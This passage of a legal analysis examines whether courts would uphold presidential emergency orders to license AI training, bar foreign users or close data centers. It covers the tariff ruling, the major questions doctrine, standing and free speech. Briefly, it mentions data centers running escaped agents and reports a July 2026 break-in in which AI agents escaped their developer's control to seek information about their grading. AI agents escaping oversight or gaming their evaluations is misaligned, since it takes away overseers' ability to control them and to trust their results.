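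The department replied that the plant had supplied more than 650 megawatts every day from January 21 to February 1, 2026, during severe winter storms. PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026) reported the department's claim that its emergency orders had probably saved hundreds of lives. Those benefits would be a good reason to keep the plant, but they do not show that officials faced an emergency when they signed the order in May 2025.

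The government could distinguish the case fairly easily. The Federal Power Act, unlike the NEA, lets people challenge the department's orders in court and describes the kinds of shortage that count as an emergency. The ruling also concerned a cabinet secretary, and courts are more reluctant to second-guess a president.

### Findings about invasion and unrest

Courts have recently reviewed several presidential findings under laws other than the NEA. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a president detain and deport citizens of a hostile country during a declared war or an "invasion or predatory incursion" by a foreign government. In March 2025 Trump invoked it against alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. In April the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. J.G.G.* that detainees could challenge the government's interpretation of the act, but that they had to sue where the government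 was holding them.

Fernando Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, then accepted the facts Trump's proclamation stated about the gang but interpreted the law himself, ruling that those facts did not describe an invasion or predatory incursion. Stephanie Haines, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, concluded that the gang's conduct could be a predatory incursion. In September 2025, two of three appeals judges in New Orleans agreed with Rodriguez's result. The full court set their decision aside by agreeing to rehear the case, so the decision is now useful only for its reasoning.

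This approach would make an AI declaration harder to defend. A court could accept that experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent over ten years and still rule that such a risk is not a "national emergency." Better evidence for the forecast would not help the president, because the dispute would be about the meaning of the term.

In the National Guard cases, judges also looked at the facts. A president can take control of a state's Guard during an invasion or a rebellion, or when "unable with the regular forces" to execute the laws. After Trump sent the Guard to Los Angeles in June 2025, a federal appeals court held that judges could review his decision, but it asked only whether he had made a colorable assessment within a "range of honest judgment", a phrase from *Sterling*. The court sided with him because protesters had attacked federal officers and property.

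That October, Judge Karin Immergut considered Trump's decision to send the Guard to Portland, Oregon, where recent protests had been small. She applied the same lenient test and called his determination "simply untethered to the facts". An appeals court in Chicago also found too little evidence to justify a deployment in Illinois. In December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let the Illinois deployment go ahead. The justices relied on the term "regular forces", which they thought probably meant the military, so they did not settle how far courts should trust a president's account of events.

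In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs on another ground and did not decide whether courts can review emergency declarations. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government "asserts" that they are unreviewable, in a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined.

### How courts treat predictions of harm

The president's lawyers would also cite cases in which the Supreme Court accepted a prediction without demanding proof. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), some Americans challenged a ban on helping foreign terrorist groups because they wanted to teach one of them, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to settle disputes peacefully through international law. The government predicted that even this help could support violence, for instance by giving the group legitimacy. The court upheld the ban and wrote that the government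 need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" when it tries to prevent harm to national security.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government predicted that China might make the company hand over Americans' data, which TikTok argued was unlikely. The Court accepted that China might not have done so yet, but considered the prediction a reasonable inference from substantial evidence.

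In 2020, Judge Beetlestone gave much the same danger little weight and blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, but Congress had not yet passed a law about the app.

In both cases, the Supreme Court had to decide whether a law violated the right to free speech, and Congress and the executive agreed about the danger. Congress can legislate on a forecast without an emergency because making policy is its job, and a court would be unlikely to ask whether 5 percent was high enough for a licensing law. A president who makes the same forecast under the NEA gains powers that are otherwise unavailable. If a court accepts that forecast without question, the president decides the limits of the president's own authority.

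However, courts sometimes defer to a president's prediction alone. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, under a law that applies whenever the president "finds" that letting people in would harm the national interest. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that this law "exudes deference". The NEA has no such wording, so a challenger could argue that a declaration under it deserves less deference.

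### The arguments for and against review

Courts give undefined words their ordinary meaning, as the D.C. Circuit did in the coal-plant case, so judges have some way to tell an emergency from an ordinary problem, though opponents of review say they have none. Im proposed a test for economic emergencies that requires a sudden disruption, a foreign source and a narrowly tailored remedy. The foreign-source requirement would suit IEEPA better than a domestic emergency. Even with a test, a judge would have to decide how likely and how close a danger must be, which is partly a policy choice. This seems a good reason for judges to defer to the president in close cases, though not in every case.

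In the border-wall hearing, Burnham argued that Congress did not want courts involved because the NEA has a "robust congressional enforcement scheme". McFadden said it would be surprising if "any old district judge" could undo what Congress had left alone, E&E News (2019) reported. Brian Segee, a lawyer for the challengers, called the scheme a "slender and insufficient" reason to keep courts out. Segee seems to have had the better argument, because Congress had not left the border emergency alone. Both houses had voted twice to end it, and Trump had vetoed both resolutions.

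One argument for judicial deference is that a president has intelligence agencies and can act in hours, while a judge sees only what the parties file. If a judge wrongly blocks an order and a catastrophe follows, an appeal can't undo the harm. This is a serious argument in an AI case, but taken to its conclusion, it would let a president escape review by predicting a large enough disaster. Lenient review is a better answer, because a judge can give the president the benefit of the doubt about the facts and still require some factual basis for the declaration.

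If courts can never review a declaration, a president could declare an emergency because the other party is ahead in the polls, and Congress could end it only with a veto-proof majority. Defenders of the government's position would answer that courts still enforce the limits in whatever statute the president uses. That answer is more reassuring for IEEPA, which has several conditions, than for section 606(c), which leaves most of the judgment to the president once there is a proclamation.

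**Delegation.** The plaintiffs in the Texas case argued that if the NEA authorized Trump's proclamation, the Act itself was unconstitutional, because Congress may not hand over its lawmaking power without guidance. They said a court could decide this even if it could not review the proclamation (Niskanen Center, *Plaintiffs Opposition and Reply*, 2020). The argument is unlikely to succeed, because the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law on that theory since 1935. It may still encourage judges to read some limit into "national emergency" to avoid the constitutional question.

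A court would probably still decline to rule that there is no AI emergency. The older cases mostly favor the president, and judges can usually decide a challenge on a narrower ground. But the Guard and coal-plant rulings give a judge who wants to review a declaration much more legal support than McFadden had in 2020.

### Who could sue over Order A

To have standing, a challenger must show an actual or imminent injury that the order causes and a court can remedy. A developer planning a training run above the licensing threshold would qualify easily. A cloud company that lost a contract for such a run probably would too, and so might a state whose university wanted to train a large model. A citizen whose only complaint was that the president was exaggerating would lack standing.

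The standing rules are oddly strict compared with the rules for presidents declaring emergencies. A president may be able to declare an emergency over a harm that might happen in ten years, but a company that sues because it might train a large model in ten years would lose for lack of an imminent injury. The government objected to "speculative" harm in the energy case, which suggests that it would make this argument.

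The declaration alone would injure hardly anyone, so a developer would usually wait for the licensing rule before suing, but it would not have to break the rule first. Under *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), companies can challenge a regulation before anyone enforces it if they must otherwise choose between expensive compliance and serious penalties. Suppose the rule takes effect on June 1, 2027, and a developer has booked $500 million of computing for a run starting in July. The developer could sue as soon as the department published the rule and ask for a preliminary injunction to suspend the rule during the case.

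To get a preliminary injunction, the developer would have to show that it would probably win, that waiting would cause it irreparable harm, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favored an injunction. A forecast of catastrophe could matter a good deal in that decision even if the judge doubted that there was an emergency. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), an injunction generally protects only the parties who sued, although a court may still be able to set aside an agency's rule for everyone.

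The developer would name the official who enforces the rule as a defendant, because courts rarely issue orders against a president. It could challenge the rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, but it could not use that act to challenge the declaration, since the president is not an agency. It would instead argue that the president had made the declaration without legal authority. *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) is an obstacle to that argument, because the Supreme Court held that courts cannot review a decision that a statute leaves to the president's discretion. The parties would argue about whether the NEA gives the president discretion to decide whether an emergency exists, or only whether to declare one that does.

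Even a developer that won this argument might still need a license. If the president had also based Order A on a statute that requires no emergency declaration, the license requirement could remain in force without one, and a judge would have little reason to decide whether an emergency existed.

The evidence a court would want depends on how closely it was willing to look:

| Question for the court | Where it comes from | How the 5 percent forecast would do |
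|---|---|---|
| None; the declaration is a political question | *Center for Biological Diversity v. Trump* | The president wins without producing the forecast |
| Is the declaration an obvious mistake? | *Chastleton* | Probably not, since no observation refutes it |
| Is it within a range of honest judgment? | *Sterling* and the Guard cases | Probably, if qualified experts made the estimate |
| Do the stated facts fit the legal term? | The Alien Enemies Act cases | Uncertain, because ten years is a long time for an emergency |
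| Does the risk call for immediate action? | The coal-plant case | Probably not, unless something dangerous is about to happen |

A judge who reached the last two questions would probably give more weight to a laboratory's letter about a dangerous training run planned for August than to another survey of experts. Utility Dive reported that, at the argument over the coal plant, the government's lawyer accepted that an emergency order under section 202(c) needs "substantial evidence commensurate with the scope of the order". If a judge applied that standard to Order A, the government would need evidence about large models in general, because evidence about one dangerous model would justify restricting only that model.

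The government might offer to show the judge classified evidence. But the Supreme Court relied only on the public record in the TikTok case, so a president would be unwise to keep the best evidence secret.

The developer would look for signs that officials did not believe there was an emergency. Before the 2019 declaration, the Constitutional Accountability Center pointed out that none of the intelligence chiefs at a Senate briefing had described a security crisis at the border. It also noted that Trump had said his decision would depend on whether he could make a deal with Congress. The developer might find that the government was buying the same AI models for its own agencies, or that the president had offered to drop the licenses in return for an unrelated concession.

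## Whether courts will uphold the power claimed

Even if a court accepts the declaration or declines to review it, the president still has to show that a statute authorizes each AI order. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has blocked three very large measures that relied on emergency powers, and it did not rule in any of those cases that there was no emergency.

### The tariff ruling

In early 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and over large trade deficits, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs in response to both. The drug tariffs started at 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods. The deficit tariffs were at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner, with higher rates for dozens of countries. He changed the rates often. In April he raised the deficit tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to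 84 percent, and the next day to 125 percent, which brought the total on most Chinese goods to 145 percent.

Several small businesses and 12 states sued. On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The justices split into three groups:

| Justices | Tariffs under IEEPA | Major questions doctrine |
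|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Unlawful | Applies, even to emergency statutes |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Unlawful | Unnecessary, because an ordinary reading of the statute is enough |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Lawful | Does not apply to foreign affairs, and IEEPA was clear anyway |

Chief Justice Roberts wrote for all six justices in the majority on the meaning of IEEPA. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and a tariff is a tax on imports. The government admitted that presidents have no power of their own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so it had to find the power in the statute. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" importation, and Roberts concluded that regulating does not include taxing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can regulate share trading, but the government conceded that the agency cannot tax it. The government could not name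 any federal law in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also lets a president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

The government argued that a president who can ban imports can also take the milder step of imposing tariffs on them. Roberts answered that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises money. The government also pointed to President Nixon's import surcharge of 1971, which an appeals court had upheld under an older law with the same wording. Roberts replied that one ruling from a specialized court does not settle what a term means. The majority did not otherwise decide how far the power to regulate imports extends.

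Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion about the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, the executive needs clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance, and a general phrase that could be read to include them is not enough. Roberts noted that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost half a century. He also thought the stakes were much larger than in earlier cases. The government had cited projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion and said that trade deals based on them could be worth $15 trillion.

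The government had asked for an exception for emergency statutes. Roberts refused, quoting Justice Jackson's warning in the steel seizure case that emergency powers tend to kindle emergencies. He thought a Congress worried about losing its powers would give them away only in clear language. If a majority had joined this passage, it would be the part of the decision most damaging to a president who wanted to license AI.

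Justice Elena Kagan reached the same result without the doctrine. She counted nine verbs in IEEPA's main clause, such as "block" and "prohibit", and eleven kinds of dealings they apply to, such as importing and transferring property. That makes 99 combinations, one of which is "regulate importation". None of the other 98 involves raising money, so the phrase fits with them if it means setting a quota or requiring a quarantine, but not if it means imposing a tax.

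Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, considered tariffs a traditional way to regulate imports. He found it strange that a president could block everything China sells to the United States but could not charge a $1 tariff on it. He also argued that the major questions doctrine has no place in foreign affairs, where Congress often grants broad powers on purpose. Roberts disagreed, at least about tariffs. Kavanaugh counted six of the nine justices who would apparently not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, since the three dissenters reject it there and Kagan's group does not accept it at all. He called whether it applies there "at least an open" question.

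### Student loans and vaccines

The HEROES Act of 2003, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, lets the education secretary "waive or modify" the rules on federal student loans in connection with a national emergency. As SCOTUSblog recounts, Secretary Betsy DeVos used it to suspend repayments and interest at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2022 the Biden administration planned to use it to cancel up to $10,000 of debt for each borrower who earned less than $125,000, and up to $20,000 for those who had received a grant for poorer students. The plan covered 43 million borrowers and $430 billion of debt.

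In *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Supreme Court (2023) rejected the plan by six votes to three. Roberts wrote that to "modify" a rule means to change it moderately, but the secretary had written a new loan program. Earlier secretaries had used the act for small matters, such as reducing the number of tax forms borrowers had to file. In a paper also titled *Biden v. Nebraska*, Shugerman (2023) wrote that the Court struck down the plan as "an executive overreach of the emergency powers delegated by Congress".

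The government had argued that Congress left the power vague so that the secretary could respond to unforeseen emergencies. Kagan agreed in dissent that more serious problems call for more serious measures. This is the best argument a president could make for using a vague statute against an AI catastrophe, since few problems would be more serious. But the majority answered that the question was "who has the authority" to act, not whether anyone should. Only two other justices joined Roberts's discussion of the emergency argument in the tariff case, but six had rejected it in 2023, so it has little chance of success.

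The vaccine case concerned an emergency rule for workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency standard without first taking public comments if workers face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or a new hazard and the standard is necessary to protect them. Before the pandemic, OSHA had issued nine emergency standards. Opponents challenged six of them in court, and courts fully upheld only one of the six.

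In November 2021 OSHA used the power to require employers with at least 100 workers to ensure that each was either vaccinated or tested weekly and masked. The rule covered about 84 million people. The Supreme Court blocked it in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), usually called *NFIB v. OSHA*. The majority reasoned that OSHA may regulate workplace dangers, whereas people can catch COVID-19 anywhere. It also objected that the rule was a "blunt instrument" that treated most lifeguards the same as medics. Under the ruling, OSHA could still regulate jobs where the virus posed a special danger.

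A licensing rule for AI could be blunt in the same way. If Order A applies to every model above a set size, the developer of a large weather model would need the same license as the developer of a model that can break into computers.

The government sometimes wins these cases. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court let the health department require vaccination for millions of health workers. The statute did not mention vaccines, as Kavanaugh pointed out in his tariff dissent, but the department already imposed safety precautions on health workers, so the new rule was close to its usual work. A president has the best chance of defending an AI order that resembles something the government already does under the same statute.

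### A license to train AI models

Order A would almost certainly raise a major question. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of proposals to restrict dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) have no doubt that licensing AI would raise one. They note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024.

Order A could easily cost enough to raise a major question, although the size of the industry is not a measure of that cost. If developers spent $100 billion a year on computers for training, and waiting for licenses left those computers idle for three months, the delay alone would cost $25 billion. The Supreme Court has seen a major question in an eviction ban with an economic effect of nearly $50 billion and in a climate rule with compliance costs in the billions.

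Order A would bind only a few companies, whereas the vaccine rule reached 84 million workers. That difference helps the president's case, but probably not enough. The climate rule that the court rejected in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) applied to power plants, and the justices were concerned about its effect on the country's whole energy supply. A president who says that AI may cause a catastrophe will also find it hard to argue that licensing AI is a minor matter.

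Gorsuch and Kavanaugh disagreed about tariffs but used the same four clues to decide whether Congress had clearly granted a power. For the AI orders, they give these answers:

| Clue | Order A under section 606(c) of the Communications Act | Order B under IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a new use of an old statute? | Yes; Congress wrote the wording on devices in 1951, and no president seems to have used it | Partly; presidents often ban dealings with foreigners, but rarely with all of them |
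| Has the executive long read the statute this way? | No | Yes for bans on dealings with particular countries and people |
| Does the subject suit the official's expertise? | Doubtful; section 606 is about communications | Yes, if the president is responding to a foreign threat |
| Is the wording obscure? | Yes; it concerns aids to navigation | No; it lets the president "prohibit" transactions |

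The Defense Production Act would not support Order A much better. Mark and Scher agree that it is meant to increase supplies, and a license requirement goes much further than President Biden's reporting requirement. No president has required a license to train an AI model.

Courts would not uphold Order A merely because an agency read an unclear statute broadly enough to support it. They used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation in such cases, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, although an agency's reasoning may still persuade them.

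Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before the government could license frontier models. The tariff ruling, which came after they wrote, strengthens that conclusion. However, they say that an "Emergency Powers Act" may allow the government to restrict dangerous AI "in a true emergency". They apparently mean the NEA, which grants no such power, and they do not discuss the statutes it activates.

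Congress's inaction could also count against the president. In the student loan case, the Supreme Court noted that one Congress had considered more than 80 student loan bills, and that the secretary had put in place a program Congress had chosen not to enact. Members of Congress have also proposed AI bills, but Congress has not passed a licensing law. The president might argue that this deadlock justifies acting. Gorsuch addressed that complaint in the tariff case, writing that laws are hard to pass by design because the process forces people to compromise.

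Order A's chances look even worse when the justices' likely votes are counted. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito objected to using the major questions doctrine in foreign affairs, but they have supported it in domestic cases, and Order A is domestic. With Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, that makes six justices who could apply the doctrine to Order A. Thomas went furthest in the president's favor on tariffs, arguing that Congress may hand over most of its power over foreign commerce. But he would not let Congress hand over the power to make rules that take away people's life, liberty or property. Order A could come close to being such a rule if it punished Americans for training a model without permission.

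The justices differ about how explicit Congress has to be. Gorsuch wants specific language, while Barrett accepts less obvious clues from context. Neither approach requires a statute to use the word "AI". A law that let the president license "any computer system capable of mass casualties" would probably satisfy both, but no such law exists.

In the tariff case, Kavanaugh wrote that Trump had in essence "checked the wrong statutory box", since other laws allow a president to impose tariffs under certain conditions. But a president who lost over Order A would have no similar law to turn to.

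Order C might avoid the doctrine if it were narrow enough. Closing two data centers for a week because they were running escaped agents would hardly be a decision of vast economic significance. A court would then read section 606 in the ordinary way, and the president would still have to explain why a data center counts as a radio device or a wire facility. If the order closed every large data center in the country, the doctrine would surely apply too.

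Even an unlawful order can have much of its intended effect before a court stops it. The trade court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but they remained in effect until February 2026 because the lower courts paused their own decisions (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026). Importers can at least ask for refunds, but if Order A stopped a developer from training a model for nine months before a court struck it down, the developer could not recover that time.

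### Why a ban on foreign users is easier to defend

The tariff ruling is a much smaller problem for Order B. The six-justice majority relied heavily on the difference between taxing and regulating, and a ban on foreign users raises no money. IEEPA expressly lets a president "prohibit" transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. A foreign bank's contract with an American AI developer fits that description, although IEEPA's other conditions, especially its exemption for informational materials, would still apply.

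The opinions on both sides support this reading. Roberts cited two past bans as examples of what IEEPA allows, one on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and one on dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. Kagan and the justices who joined her agreed that the statute lets a president restrict and control foreign commerce. Kavanaugh wrote that even the plaintiffs accepted that it allows complete embargoes.

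Some commentators have read the ruling more broadly. A Cato Institute article suggests that if Trump had won the tariff case, a Democratic president could have declared a climate emergency in 2029 and used IEEPA to ban imports of gasoline-powered cars with "no serious legal obstacle." Trump lost, but such a president would still seem to face few legal obstacles, because he or she would be banning imports rather than taxing them, and IEEPA lists the power to prohibit importation. A challenger could dispute whether gasoline cars are an unusual foreign threat, or whether the ban deals with that threat, but the majority's reading of "regulate" would not help much.

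The major questions doctrine would be the main danger to Order B from this line of cases. Kavanaugh warned that Roberts's reasoning, if taken at face value, would rule out import quotas as well as tariffs. That reasoning could also threaten a ban on all foreign users of large models, which might cost American developers billions of dollars in sales. But only three justices were willing to apply the doctrine to foreign affairs.

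Gorsuch suggested a way to win over even some of those three. He thought the doctrine might have less force when a statute overlaps with powers the Constitution gives the president, such as command of the armed forces. The power to regulate foreign commerce, however, belongs to Congress. The president would therefore do better to defend Order B as a way to keep foreign armies from using American models in cyberattacks than as a policy on AI exports. That defense would be more convincing for a ban on users in a few hostile countries than for one that included Canadian hospitals.

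A president could also lose the case by making Order B milder. Suppose the president let foreigners keep using the models if they paid the Treasury 10 percent of the subscription price. Customers and developers would prefer the charge to a ban, but it would raise revenue, and six justices have held that IEEPA's power to regulate does not include taxing. Kavanaugh complained about the oddity of letting a president ban a transaction but not charge for it. As a result, a president who cannot find a workable exemption from the ban may not be able to sell exemptions instead.

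### Inherent power and the steel case

A president who can't find a suitable statute might claim power directly from the Constitution, as the 2023 New Republic essay recommended. The leading case on such claims is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike and American troops fighting in Korea, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the steel mills to keep them running.

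The justices ruled against Truman by six votes to three, though the Cato Institute article points out that he had reasons to expect to win. Democratic presidents had appointed all nine justices, American forces had suffered more than 100,000 casualties, and President Roosevelt had seized plants in 1941 without interference from the courts.

Jackson's concurring opinion has become the standard framework for judging such claims. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the answer is uncertain and may depend on events. He placed the steel seizure among the weakest cases because Congress had passed laws on labor disputes and on when the government could seize property, and Truman had not followed them. Congress had also rejected a proposal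 in 1947 to allow seizures to prevent strikes.

Congress has similarly passed laws on subjects related to AI licensing. When it passed IEEPA in 1977, it deliberately took away the president's peacetime power over purely domestic transactions. It has since passed laws on export controls and on investment in Chinese AI companies, but none of these laws requires an American developer to get a license before training a model in the United States. A challenger would say that Order A claims a power Congress decided presidents should not have.

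The president's lawyers would answer that Congress was not thinking about AI in 1977, and that its silence on licensing leaves the question open. That is a reasonable argument for putting Order A in Jackson's uncertain middle group, but events matter in that group, and a 5 percent risk over ten years supports the president much less than an attack in progress would. If AI agents were disabling hospitals, a court might well let the president shut down the computers running them for a few days, even without a clear statute. It would be much less likely to accept a permanent licensing office on the same basis.

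The president's best modern precedent is *Dames & Moore*, in which the Supreme Court upheld President Reagan's suspension of American claims against Iran even though IEEPA did not authorize it. In the tariff case, the Court called that decision "exceedingly narrow". Even if it were broader, the decision would not help Order A much, because Congress had long accepted presidential settlements of foreign claims but has no history of accepting presidential licensing of domestic research.

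Relying on inherent power would at least avoid the major questions doctrine. Gorsuch wrote that the doctrine does not apply when presidents use only their own constitutional powers. But to defend Order A this way, a president would need to identify a constitutional power to decide which computer programs Americans may create, and the steel case suggests that a serious danger does not give the president one.

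### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment would limit Order A even if a statute clearly authorized it. Developers could argue that requiring a license to train a model is like requiring one to write a book. Courts distrust rules that require permission before speaking, known as prior restraints, because such rules let officials silence people who have done nothing wrong.

The argument depends partly on whether an AI model is speech. Mark and Scher think the answer differs for different parts of it:

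- The weights are probably not protected, for much the same reason that LawAI gives: they instruct a machine, not a human reader.
- The algorithms for training and running the model probably are protected, because engineers write them, read them and discuss them.
- The model's answers probably are too, at least when a person uses the model to express something.

The main precedent for protecting AI model weights as speech is a 1999 appeals court ruling about Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish without a government license. The court protected Snuffle's source code, which programmers can read. It did not extend that protection to object code, which gives instructions to a computer, and weights look more like object code.

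The comparison is sensible but may not settle the matter. A digital recording of a song is also a long string of numbers that nobody reads, but the government could not ban it on that ground, because a machine turns those numbers into sound that people listen to. A developer could argue that weights deserve the same treatment, because a machine uses them to produce text. The Snuffle ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's answers are speech. Mark and Scher themselves advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI models a high level of protection.

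They still think courts could uphold a licensing system if it has clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. Order A, as described so far, has none of these safeguards. An official could leave an application unanswered for a year, or refuse a license because the developer's last chatbot had criticized the president. A better order would publish the safety tests in advance and require a decision within, say, 60 days.

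What those tests measure would also matter. Courts are more lenient toward a rule that applies regardless of what people say, such as a limit on noise, than toward one aimed at particular topics. A licensing threshold based on computing power applies regardless of topic. But if an official refused a license because a model's answers included instructions for making a virus, the refusal would be based on content, and the government would probably have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. National security can be a compelling interest, as the Supreme Court found when it upheld the ban on helping foreign terrorist groups.

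Most of this analysis concerns releasing a model or giving customers access to it. Order A applies earlier, before anyone has received an answer from the model. That probably helps the government, because running computers looks more like conduct than speech. The developer would reply that restricting an earlier step can also prevent speech, as a ban on making printing plates would stop a newspaper. A court could agree and still uphold a carefully written licensing requirement, since courts have often allowed regulation of what software does.

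Courts would be much less likely to uphold a license that prohibited developers from publishing their research. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher know of no clear precedent for banning publication because of a speculative risk, even an existential one. The risk in the bomb case was less speculative because the government could point to what such weapons had already done.

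In September 2025, they wrote that they expected judges reviewing licenses to take the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons more seriously than the risk of losing control of a model, which some courts may find too abstract. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave the government a real example of agents escaping their developer's control, but a judge could still ask how a break-in by agents seeking information about their grading leads to a catastrophe.
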